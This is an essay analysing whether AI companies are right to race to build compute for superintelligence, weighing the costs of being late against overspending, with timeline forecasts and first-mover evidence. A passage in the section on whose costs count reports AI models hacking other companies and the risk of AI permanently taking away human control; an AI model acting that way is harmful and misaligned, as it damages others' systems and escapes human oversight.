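# Is racing to build transformative AI justified because going too slow costs more than overspending?

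## What the argument says and who makes it

According to the asymmetry argument, a builder of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loses more by going too slowly than by spending too much, so anyone unsure of the right pace should lean towards the faster one. Heads of the largest AI companies use this argument to defend their spending on data centers. Related arguments apply to countries, which fear that a rival will build the technology first, and to humanity as a whole, because people die waiting for cures that AI could help find. These arguments are usually about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Transformative AI is a lower bar, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

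Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made this argument briefly in September 2025. Meta had just pledged to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, covering data centers, other infrastructure and its American business operations. Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath on the Access podcast that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Zuckerberg and Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, 2025; quoted in Smith, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, 2025). He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years when it turns out to be possible in three. That company would be "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

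Companies spend the money on compute, which is the chips, data centers and power they use to train and run AI. Training produces a model, which then runs each time somebody uses it.

Three years from Zuckerberg's interview is 2028, and five is 2030. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are still short of superintelligence.

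### The premises

Written out in steps, Zuckerberg's reasoning looks like this:

1. Nobody knows the arrival date, the date at which superintelligence becomes possible.
2. A company has to order compute years before it can use it.
3. If superintelligence arrives before the company is ready, the company loses a great deal. This loss is the cost of being late.
4. If the compute is ready before the company needs it, or the company never needs it, the loss is smaller and the company survives. This loss is the cost of overbuilding.
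5. So the company should build for an early arrival date.

Few people would dispute that the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. On the October 2025 investor call where Meta (2025) set out its plan to build early, Zuckerberg described forecasts, or timelines, ranging from a few years to seven or longer. The uncertainty matters because companies can't buy compute on the day they need it. New sites need power, land and permits, as OpenAI notes of its own plans. A company that wants compute in 2028 therefore has to guess in 2026 how much it will need. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked how the company would close the gap between demand and capacity that year. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, replied that this was "a function of what we have done in the prior years".

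The argument depends most on the cost of being late, which Zuckerberg described in the least detail. He put a figure on the smaller loss, from overspending, but not on the larger one. The argument also depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive early, because a very unlikely loss of a trillion dollars can deserve less worry than a probable loss of two hundred billion.

Zuckerberg thought an AI bubble "quite possible". In Heath's notes on the interview, Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Zuckerberg compares the present boom with the railroads and the fiber-optic cables of the dot-com years. He said both ended up more valuable than their promoters had expected, but the builders took on too much debt, demand faltered for a while, and many of them went out of business. That history counts against the fourth premise, that overbuilders survive. But Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta's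 survival does not depend on AI succeeding, as Lazarus reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (2025). He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have to keep raising money, partly in conditions outside their control. The premise is therefore plausible for a company with a large profitable business, but may well be false for one that lives on new investment.

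### Pichai and Altman

Pichai had made much the same argument fourteen months before Zuckerberg. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), Ross Sandler, an analyst at the bank Barclays, suggested that the industry might have too much capacity by the following year. Pichai answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here". He said that if Google did build too much, the infrastructure would last a long time and other parts of the company could use it. With "for us here", Pichai limited his claim to Google, which can use spare machines for Search, YouTube and its cloud business.

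Alphabet's capital spending in that quarter was $13 billion. Two years later it was $44.9 billion, and S&P Global (2026) reported that the company had raised its full-year 2026 plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

Pichai's defence of the spending had changed by then. At a summit in India in February 2026 he said that the investment "makes sense given the economy we are seeing" and pointed to surging cloud demand, as Nolan reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says AI spending still makes sense* (2026). On the first-quarter earnings call he said that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher with more compute, according to Business Chief's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai Announces Record Earnings Quarter*. In June, while raising about $85 billion from new shares, Alphabet (2026) told investors that demand was "meaningfully exceeding our available supply". Unlike Zuckerberg's argument,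 this one is about sales lost this year for lack of compute, and it doesn't depend on when or whether superintelligence arrives. Unmet cloud demand is therefore weak evidence of what a company would lose by reaching superintelligence two years late.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made his case after his finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in early November 2025 that the US government might "backstop" the company's infrastructure loans. That would have left taxpayers liable if OpenAI defaulted. Friar took the remark back, and on November 6 Altman posted a clarification. He wrote that the risk of too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*). This goes further than Zuckerberg's remark because it compares how likely the two mistakes are,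 as well as how serious. Like Pichai, Altman pointed to a present shortage. According to CIOL (2025), he said that OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its products and delaying new features, and that big projects take years to build.

OpenAI had far less room for error than Google or Meta. It was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, while its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Altman acknowledged that the company might not survive a mistake on that scale. SpaceDaily's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025) quotes him as writing that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail" and that other companies would "continue on doing good work". In effect, he replaced the premise that an overbuilding company will survive with the premise that other companies will.

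All three men run companies that need investors to tolerate the spending. Their statements are good evidence of how they defend it in public, but much weaker evidence that going too slow would cost more than overspending.

### Whose costs count

Zuckerberg, Pichai and Altman were each weighing a single company's gains against its losses. When the argument is applied to a country, the loss from going slowly is that a rival state gets ahead. Zuckerberg made this version of the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, where he wrote that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. When the argument is applied to humanity, the loss falls on everyone who would have benefited sooner. In *The AI Action Summit*, a speech in Paris, Pichai (2025) described AI at work on drug design, screening for preventable blindness and flood warnings,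 then told the assembled leaders, "The biggest risk could be missing out."

The three versions have the same structure, so it is easy to switch between them without noticing. But a premise can be true in one version and false in another. Suppose OpenAI builds too little and Google reaches superintelligence two years before it. Being late could ruin OpenAI, but humanity would lose little or nothing from OpenAI's delay, because it would already have superintelligence from Google.

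Altman's remark about other companies carrying on supports the same conclusion, as does one by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout because the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, the most capable of their time. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote, as Gülen reported in *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats “backstop” proposal* (2025). Both men were talking about companies that fail by overspending, but if others can replace a bankrupt company, they can also replace a slow one. A company may reply that the world would be worse off with a competitor in the lead. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the competitor would behave and needs separate evidence.

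Humanity also has to count catastrophe risk, which Zuckerberg's example leaves out. This is the probability that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their own future. In the example, a company that makes either mistake loses only money or market position. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" (Fortune, 2025), but critics doubt that he has reckoned with them. In August 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to at least three recent occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked what makes Meta think that it, or anyone, could stay in control (Fortune, 2026). Those incidents are far from a catastrophe, but if building faster makes one more likely, the harm from going too fast would not be limited to a couple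 of hundred billion dollars.

### Two meanings of speed

Whether building faster raises catastrophe risk depends partly on what a company is building. "Going fast" can mean buying compute quickly, or it can mean raising AI capabilities quickly by training models that can do things earlier models could not. A company can do a lot of one while holding back on the other.

Alphabet's budget shows how much spending on compute can differ from spending on the race to build transformative AI. Anat Ashkenazi, its finance chief, told investors that the compute in the 2026 budget would support frontier model development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, along with better consumer services and advertising, cloud customers, and side businesses. Most of these uses would continue if Google stopped pushing the frontier for a while. Much of the demand is for cheaper models anyway. Pichai (2026),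 in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported "tons of demand" for the Flash series, which gives up some ability for lower cost. The Decoder judged that a frontier model probably matters less for Google's everyday services than for the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would use spare compute in its core business if superintelligence took longer, according to AllMind's *Q3 2025 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call* (2025).

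A company could therefore buy compute as fast as Alphabet does and still practise pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. For example, it might rent most of its machines to customers and spend an extra year testing each new frontier model.

The two kinds of speed affect each other. Training a larger model takes more compute, so a company with full data centers can attempt training runs that a company without them cannot. On the same July 2026 call, Pichai announced that Google had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. (Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) Buying compute makes such a run possible, but starting it is a separate decision.

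Zuckerberg's September example is about building data centers. Someone who accepts all five steps has a reason to want the data centers built by 2028, but not yet a reason to train the most capable model they can support. To justify training that model, a defender of racing must also claim that a company that owns the compute but holds its models back will lose anyway. Zuckerberg came close to this claim in his August 2026 essay, where he wrote that any laboratory unwilling to let its AI use substantial compute to improve itself "will inherently fall behind".

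## How the two errors are weighed, and why the arrival date matters

Zuckerberg's choice between planning for three years and planning for five is a version of the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research. A newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. If each paper costs the seller $1 and sells for $4, and leftover papers are worthless, ordering one too many loses $1, while ordering one too few loses $3 in profit.

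The seller can find the best order by considering the papers one at a time. An extra paper is worth ordering if the chance of selling it, times $3, is greater than the chance of not selling it, times $1. This holds when the chance of selling it is better than one in four, so the seller should keep adding papers until the chance falls to that level. Some papers will then go unsold on about three days in four, even though the seller ordered the right number. By the same reasoning, a company may have been right to build a data center that ends up idle.

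### A rule for when to be ready

A company preparing for superintelligence has to choose a date to be ready by. Call the cost of each year that its compute stands ready too early E, and the cost of each year that it is late L. Now suppose the company considers getting ready one day later than planned. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, the company saves a day's worth of E. If it has arrived, the company loses a day's worth of L. With F as the probability that superintelligence has arrived by the planned date, delay pays as long as

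(1 − F) × E > F × L.

The company should keep pushing the date back until the two sides are equal, which happens when

F = E / (E + L).

The company should be ready by the date when the probability that superintelligence has arrived reaches E/(E + L), where E is the cost of idleness and L is the cost of lateness. If the two errors cost the same, that probability is one half, and the company should plan for the median date in its forecast. If lateness costs nine times as much as idleness, the probability is 10%, and the company should be ready much sooner.

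Someone who follows this rule can sensibly plan for a date they think unlikely. *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'* (Shein, 2025) reports a July 2025 interview in which Zuckerberg said that "we should bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years. He could plan for that date while believing that superintelligence would probably take longer.

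### Zuckerberg's example in numbers

Suppose superintelligence will arrive in either three years or five, and each idle year costs $100 billion. Two idle years would then cost $200 billion, which matches the "couple of hundred billion" that Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend. He gave no figure for being late, so assume it costs $400 billion a year.

| | Superintelligence arrives in year 3 | Superintelligence arrives in year 5 |
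|---|---|---|
| Company ready in year 3 | no loss | $200 billion |
| Company ready in year 5 | $800 billion | no loss |

If p is the probability of arrival in year three, building for year three costs $200 billion × (1 − p) on average, and building for year five costs $800 billion × p. Both cost $160 billion when p is 20%, and above that, building for year three is cheaper. At even odds, building for year three costs $100 billion on average, and building for year five costs $400 billion.

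The threshold depends a good deal on the cost of an idle year. If that cost is $250 billion, building for year three pays only when p, the chance of arrival in that year, is above 250/650, or about 38%. Someone who puts p at 30% should therefore build early at the lower idle cost but wait at $250 billion.

Both calculations assume that superintelligence arrives by year five. Chips wear out and newer ones overtake them, so it also matters whether superintelligence arrives while the company's chips are still worth running. Suppose the chips are useful for five years, with a 30% chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time. If it doesn't, a company that was ready in year three pays $500 billion for five idle years.

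How much this should worry the company depends on what it would have done under the slower plan. If it would have waited long enough to see that superintelligence was still far off, and cancelled its order without loss, the threshold for building early rises from 20% to 29%. But if it would have bought the chips for year five anyway, it would have wasted $500 billion under that plan too, so the extra loss is no reason to prefer waiting, and the threshold falls to 14%.

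| Cost of an idle year | Arrival certain by year 5 | 30% chance of no arrival, slower builder cancels | 30% chance of no arrival, slower builder buys anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| $250 billion | 38% | 56% | 27% |

The difference between the last two columns comes from option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is worth much more to a company that will use the time to reconsider.

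### What the rule leaves out

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a year of lateness costs $400 billion. If that cost is $1 trillion and an idle year still costs $100 billion, the threshold drops to 9%. At $10 trillion, it is about 1%.

People in this debate do use numbers that large. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke with Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners. Patel put the world's wages at around $50 trillion a year and said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run such a country. If missing out costs $50 trillion a year, the threshold is 0.2%, and a company should build for almost any date that it can't rule out. But no single company would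 collect all the world's wages. Because a large enough assumed loss can justify any level of spending, the argument gives little help in choosing between $100 billion and $1 trillion. A large enough loss from going too fast, such as a catastrophe, would favor slowing down just as strongly.

The rule also treats every year of lateness as equally bad. But if most of the damage comes when a rival gets there first, being a month late costs about as much as being two years late. The company should then be ready once the chance of arrival in the coming year reaches E divided by that one-off loss. If an idle year costs $100 billion and the one-off loss is $800 billion, that threshold is 12.5% a year.

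Bankruptcy is a bigger problem. The newspaper seller places an order every morning, so good days make up for bad ones and the seller can go by the average, but a company builds for superintelligence only once. If two idle years would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion, and it builds for year three but superintelligence comes in year five, its owners lose $1 trillion rather than $200 billion. Being late still costs $800 billion over the two years, so the threshold rises from 20% to 56%. Two companies with the same forecasts and data centers can therefore have good reason to make opposite choices.

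### Meta's case for building early

Meta is close to the safe end of this range. On its October 2025 earnings call, Zuckerberg said the right strategy was to "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". Most of his argument was about what Meta would do with the compute if those cases didn't happen.

Zuckerberg said that Meta's apps and advertising business was in a "compute-starved state" and would absorb much of the spare compute at a profit. Other companies were asking Meta almost every week for compute or paid access to its models, and Meta could sell them these, though it had not yet done so. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too soon, and would take "some loss and depreciation" and slow new construction while it grew into what it had. He added that Meta had repeatedly built for what it thought was an aggressive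 assumption and then found that it wanted more compute.

All of this is an argument that E is small. If Meta could earn back 80% of what its spare compute costs, an idle year would cost it $20 billion instead of $100 billion, and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 5%. Planning for the most optimistic cases would then be reasonable even for someone who thought them very unlikely.

The 80% is hard to believe at that scale. Meta took in $50.1 billion from advertising in the quarter, or about $200 billion a year. To earn $80 billion a year from spare compute through advertising alone, Meta would have to raise its advertising revenue by about 40%, even if every extra dollar were profit. In testing, a new ad-ranking model that used more compute and data raised conversions on Instagram (purchases and other actions that advertisers pay for) by more than 2%. Gains like that can justify a lot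 of spending, but they are poor evidence of what a surplus many times larger would earn, because a company normally puts its first spare chips to their best uses. Income from renting out the rest would depend on what others will pay for compute when superintelligence is late for everybody.

Meta could still survive the mistake. Its operating profit for the quarter was $20.5 billion, so a $100 billion idle year would cost it more than a year's profit at that rate. Susan Li, the finance chief, said that Meta was "staging data center sites" so that it could add capacity quickly in later years, and was forming partnerships that gave it "option value" for future compute. A prepared site without chips presumably ties up far less money than a full data center, and it shortens the wait for new capacity if superintelligence seems likely to arrive early.

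### Amodei's case for holding back

Amodei's position is different because Anthropic has no advertising business to fall back on. Patel asked him why he wasn't buying as much compute as he could get if he expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Because a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, he had to decide then how much compute to have at the end of 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He could therefore order $1 trillion a year of compute, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

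He said the same would happen if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if it came a year late. Fivefold growth would give Anthropic $250 billion of revenue against a $1 trillion bill, and a year's delay would give it $100 billion. These cases are more convincing than the $800 billion one, since investors might well cover a 20% shortfall for a company growing that fast. Still, that shortfall would be $200 billion, about the loss that Zuckerberg called "very unfortunate" and thought Meta could bear.

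The two men disagree less than this suggests, because Amodei was also buying ahead of demand. He told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough for another full tenfold rise, and that things would have to go pretty badly to put the company in financial trouble. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares the $50 billion Anthropic had announced for data centers in the United States with the $200 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026 alone and the up to $135 billion Meta planned. Amodei nevertheless described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of the biggest players. Without naming anyone, he complained that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking.

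Patel's best objection was about competition. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would gain much over buying $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt before it could benefit from its lead. This is partly why he thinks being late would do limited harm.

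An AI laboratory can also use surplus compute to speed up research, as Amodei explained with a simplified example. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to train models and half to serve customers. The customers' half brings in $150 billion, so the company makes $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the chips go to research, and the company trains stronger models but may make a loss. If demand is higher, the company makes more money but has less compute left for research. A profit above $50 billion is therefore a sign that the company underestimated demand. However, the extra research doesn't bring in money to pay for surplus chips when the bill is due.

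By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who checked old forecasts against events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue had already grown more than fivefold that year, but less than tenfold. It would have to grow another fifteenfold in fifteen months to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So Amodei seems to have been right not to order $1 trillion of compute, although Anthropic would have found customers for well more compute than fivefold growth required.

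### The lag between capability and revenue

Zuckerberg's example has one uncertain date, while Amodei's argument also depends on when enough revenue follows the capability to pay for the compute. Amodei was fairly sure about the capability. He put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take one to three. He was much less sure when the "trillions in revenue" would follow. He thought it could take one or two years and could stretch his estimate to five, though he was skeptical of that.

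Amodei's main example was medicine. An AI system might work out a cure quickly, but people would still have to test the drug, manufacture it and get it past regulators. By his account, Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to distribute widely, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. Ordinary software spreads faster, but large companies still have to put a new tool through legal and security checks. Individual developers and startups adopt Anthropic's coding tool many months before big firms do.

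Patel was unconvinced and called slow adoption an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that AI workers should be easier to take on than human ones, because an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one it already trusts. If existing firms didn't want the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own. This objection has some force, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. But it applies much less to clinical trials, where the delay comes from watching what happens to patients.

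The lag changes the calculation even for a company that forecasts the capability perfectly. Suppose revenue follows two years after superintelligence. The company that was ready in year three now pays for two unproductive years when superintelligence arrives in year three, and for four when it arrives in year five. The company that was ready in year five pays for none in the one case and two in the other, plus $800 billion if it was late. Building early now pays only if

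p > E / L.

If an idle year costs $100 billion, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%, and if it costs $250 billion, the threshold rises from 38% to 62.5%. Both calculations keep the cost of lateness at $400 billion a year. This assumption favors building early, because a company misses less revenue by being late to a product that isn't yet earning money.

The evidence on the lag so far is mixed. Todd found that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, just as most forecasters had expected, even though its abilities had improved much faster than most of them predicted. That fits Amodei's distinction. But AI companies' revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count the two companies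 had reached $100 billion by July, so AI companies can evidently earn a lot before the wider economy changes much.

### What forecasters expect

To apply the rule, a company needs a probability for each arrival date, and forecasters disagree widely about those probabilities. Todd's scoring gives some reason to favor earlier dates, because almost everyone had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

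The heads of AI companies were the main exception, and they were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, but if it did, Zuckerberg's "three years" would mean three to nine years.

Patel is one of the people whose forecasts have shortened. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI had become very good at problems with a clear test of success, and he argued that much AI research is like this, because a laboratory can check whether a new method makes training cheaper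 or a model smarter.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed amount of compute, with each improvement making the next one easier. Erdil thought there was too little evidence to expect this.

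The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a mathematical model. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. This AI is close to superintelligence, since it is defined as beating top human experts at virtually every task. The forecast came after METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

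They had also revised their forecasts earlier in 2026. One of the milestones they track is an "automated coder", AI so good that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before April, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By August it was November 2027. In less than a year, his forecast had moved earlier by about two years, which is how long Amodei says it takes to build a data center. In February, METR's own *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date, putting the near-complete automation of AI research about six years away.

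### Two forecasts under the rule

If an idle year costs $100 billion and lateness costs $400 billion, the rule sets the target date at the point when the chance of transformative AI arriving reaches 20%. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, even the lowest estimate passes 20% before the end of 2027. A company that orders compute in December 2026 and waits one to two years for it will be late. If an idle year costs $250 billion, the threshold rises to 38%, but the target date is still around the end of 2027 or soon after.

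On Erdil's forecast, the 20% date is the end of 2028. With the cheaper idle years, two forecasts that seem far apart therefore lead to dates only about a year apart, but with idle years at $250 billion the dates are very different. If Erdil's probability climbs evenly from 20% at the start of 2029 to 50% in 2040, it reaches 38% in about 2035. This calculation treats his two figures as points on one curve, although they describe slightly different events. A company using the 2035 date could wait years before ordering anything.

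In the August forecasts for an automated coder, the three forecasters again disagree much more about how late it might arrive than about how soon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date by which the milestone had a 10% chance of arriving, and those dates fell between January and June 2027. Their medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90% dates from 2030 to 2070. The disagreement matters little to a company that thinks lateness is nine times as costly as idleness, because it only needs the 10% date, but it does matter to a company that thinks the two errors are about equally costly.

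This helps the asymmetry argument, because its supporters don't have to win the debate about timelines. They do have to show that L is several times E and that the company could afford the likely outcome. If Erdil is right and a company is ready at the start of 2029, by 2040 it will have paid $1.1 trillion for 11 idle years at $100 billion each, with only an even chance that superintelligence has arrived. Under the rule, that is a fair price for insurance against being late, but hardly any company could pay it. A company that had other uses for its compute, or that stopped after a few years, would be following a different plan.

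A short timeline doesn't automatically support racing either. Lifland and colleagues, whose dates give a company the strongest reason to build at once, called for the industry to pause or substantially pace frontier development because they take catastrophe into account, which the rule does not. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, another AI researcher, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year and also wanted a pause.

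### How spending moves the date

The arrival date depends partly on how much everyone spends, though the discussion so far has treated it as something a company can forecast but can't affect. Amodei's account of AI progress puts raw compute first among the few things that matter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected progress to slow if the growth of training compute slowed. Christiano's one-in-three estimate applies only if nobody slows down, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A company that cites forecasts like these as its reason to spend is relying on dates that already assume heavy spending by the whole industry.

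For one company acting alone, the effect is probably small. Amodei says the returns to compute are logarithmic, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Across the industry, the effect could be large. He estimated that AI companies were adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that the amount was roughly tripling each year. New data centers would matter less to the arrival date if AI systems could greatly speed up research using existing compute, which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about.

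Suppose that superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving in year three if every company builds for year five, and a 30% chance if every company builds for year three. If idle years still cost $100 billion and lateness costs $400 billion, the threshold is 20%. Each company is then right to wait when they all build for year five, because 15% is below the threshold, and right to hurry when they all build for year three, because 30% is above it. In both cases, an accurate forecast supports what every company is doing.

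The average loss per company is $120 billion when they all wait and $140 billion when they all hurry. The $120 billion figure is probably too high. It is based on each company losing the full $400 billion for every year it is late, but much of that loss comes from being behind a rival that was ready.

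## What a company loses by being late

How much a late company loses depends on how long its rival's lead lasts. A company that matches its rival four months later loses a few months of sales, but one that never catches up may lose the market for good. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest in the second case, where the leader has a first-mover advantage (a lasting gain from being first that later entrants cannot copy).

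Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, two management scholars, set out the standard account of first-mover advantage in 1988. They argued that the first company can keep its technology to itself, take scarce resources before anyone else does, or win customers who then find it costly to switch. In 1998 they added that the first company can also benefit when its product becomes more useful as more people use it. In a 2012 summary of this work, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they advise suspicion of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

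### What could make an AI lead last

Compute is the most obvious scarce resource. A company that has reserved chips and power for years ahead may leave too little for a rival that orders late. But the early buyer keeps this advantage only while suppliers can't expand, and only if the newer chips its rival eventually gets don't make up for the wait. Supply was tight in 2026, as Google's unmet cloud demand showed.

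Talent is scarce too, and money doesn't always buy it. In mid-2025 Meta made offers to more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup, including one of more than $1 billion. Nobody accepted, according to WIRED reporting summarized in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* Talent protects a lead only if the best researchers stay with the leader and keep what they know to themselves. That is hard to ensure, and Lieberman and Montgomery list staff changing jobs as one way know-how leaks to rivals.

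User data protects a lead if it improves a model in ways a rival can't match with other data. Having many users is not enough. Meta's apps had billions of users when its models fell behind, though few of them were giving an AI tasks that would produce much useful training data.

Switching costs would matter if customers built so much around one company's model that they wouldn't leave for a better or cheaper one. The incentive to switch is already large. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many test results into a score called the Intelligence Index. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cost $1.04 per task against $2.75, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Some products use more than one company's models, such as GitHub's coding tool Copilot Fusion, which uses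 both Anthropic's and OpenAI's to balance performance against cost, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in October.

The last mechanism is AI that helps build the next generation of AI. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a similar cycle at Samsung, which earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, before competitors arrived, and spent them on being first to the next. An AI company could reinvest research ability instead of money. To stay ahead, it would have to gain more from its own AI than its rivals gain by copying its methods and buying access to its models.

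### How earlier pioneers fared

Studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that market pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the data overstated the advantage of being first. The main databases included only companies that had survived, and in the largest one companies classified themselves, with more than half saying they were pioneers.

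Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written as each market developed. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using 450 articles and 125 books to identify which firm had sold each product first. In the 36 categories where they could measure what happened to the pioneer, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand had ended. Pioneers had an average market share of 10%, counting the failures as zero, and only 11% still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years. MITS, for example, sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM entered in 1981 and became the market leader.

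The categories were not a random sample, and the results depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines. Lieberman and Montgomery object that it was the first to sell plain-paper copiers. They also cite studies that found advantages for pioneers. Among money market funds, the first to enter had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. In another study, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A company that discounts distant profits might still prefer to enter first.

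Pioneers seem to do much worse in markets where technology changes quickly. In Golder and Tellis' data, 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% in other goods, and they attributed the difference to faster technological change. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a later study that also covered 36 categories, found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where newer technology gave later entrants a bigger improvement. AI is an extreme case of such a market.

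Another of Golder and Tellis' findings gives more support to companies that want to race. They also followed "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market first grew quickly. Only 8% of these failed, and more than half still led their markets. On average, the early leaders had entered 13 years after the pioneer. So a company can be late to invent a product and still win, as long as it is ready when the market starts growing quickly, which is roughly what Zuckerberg wants Meta to be. The comparison is a little unfair to pioneers, though, because early leaders had already beaten their rivals once.

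### Who has led in AI

No company has kept a clear lead in AI for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines test results into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company with the highest-scoring model changed six times between April 2025 and March 2026.

| Release date | New top model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
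| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
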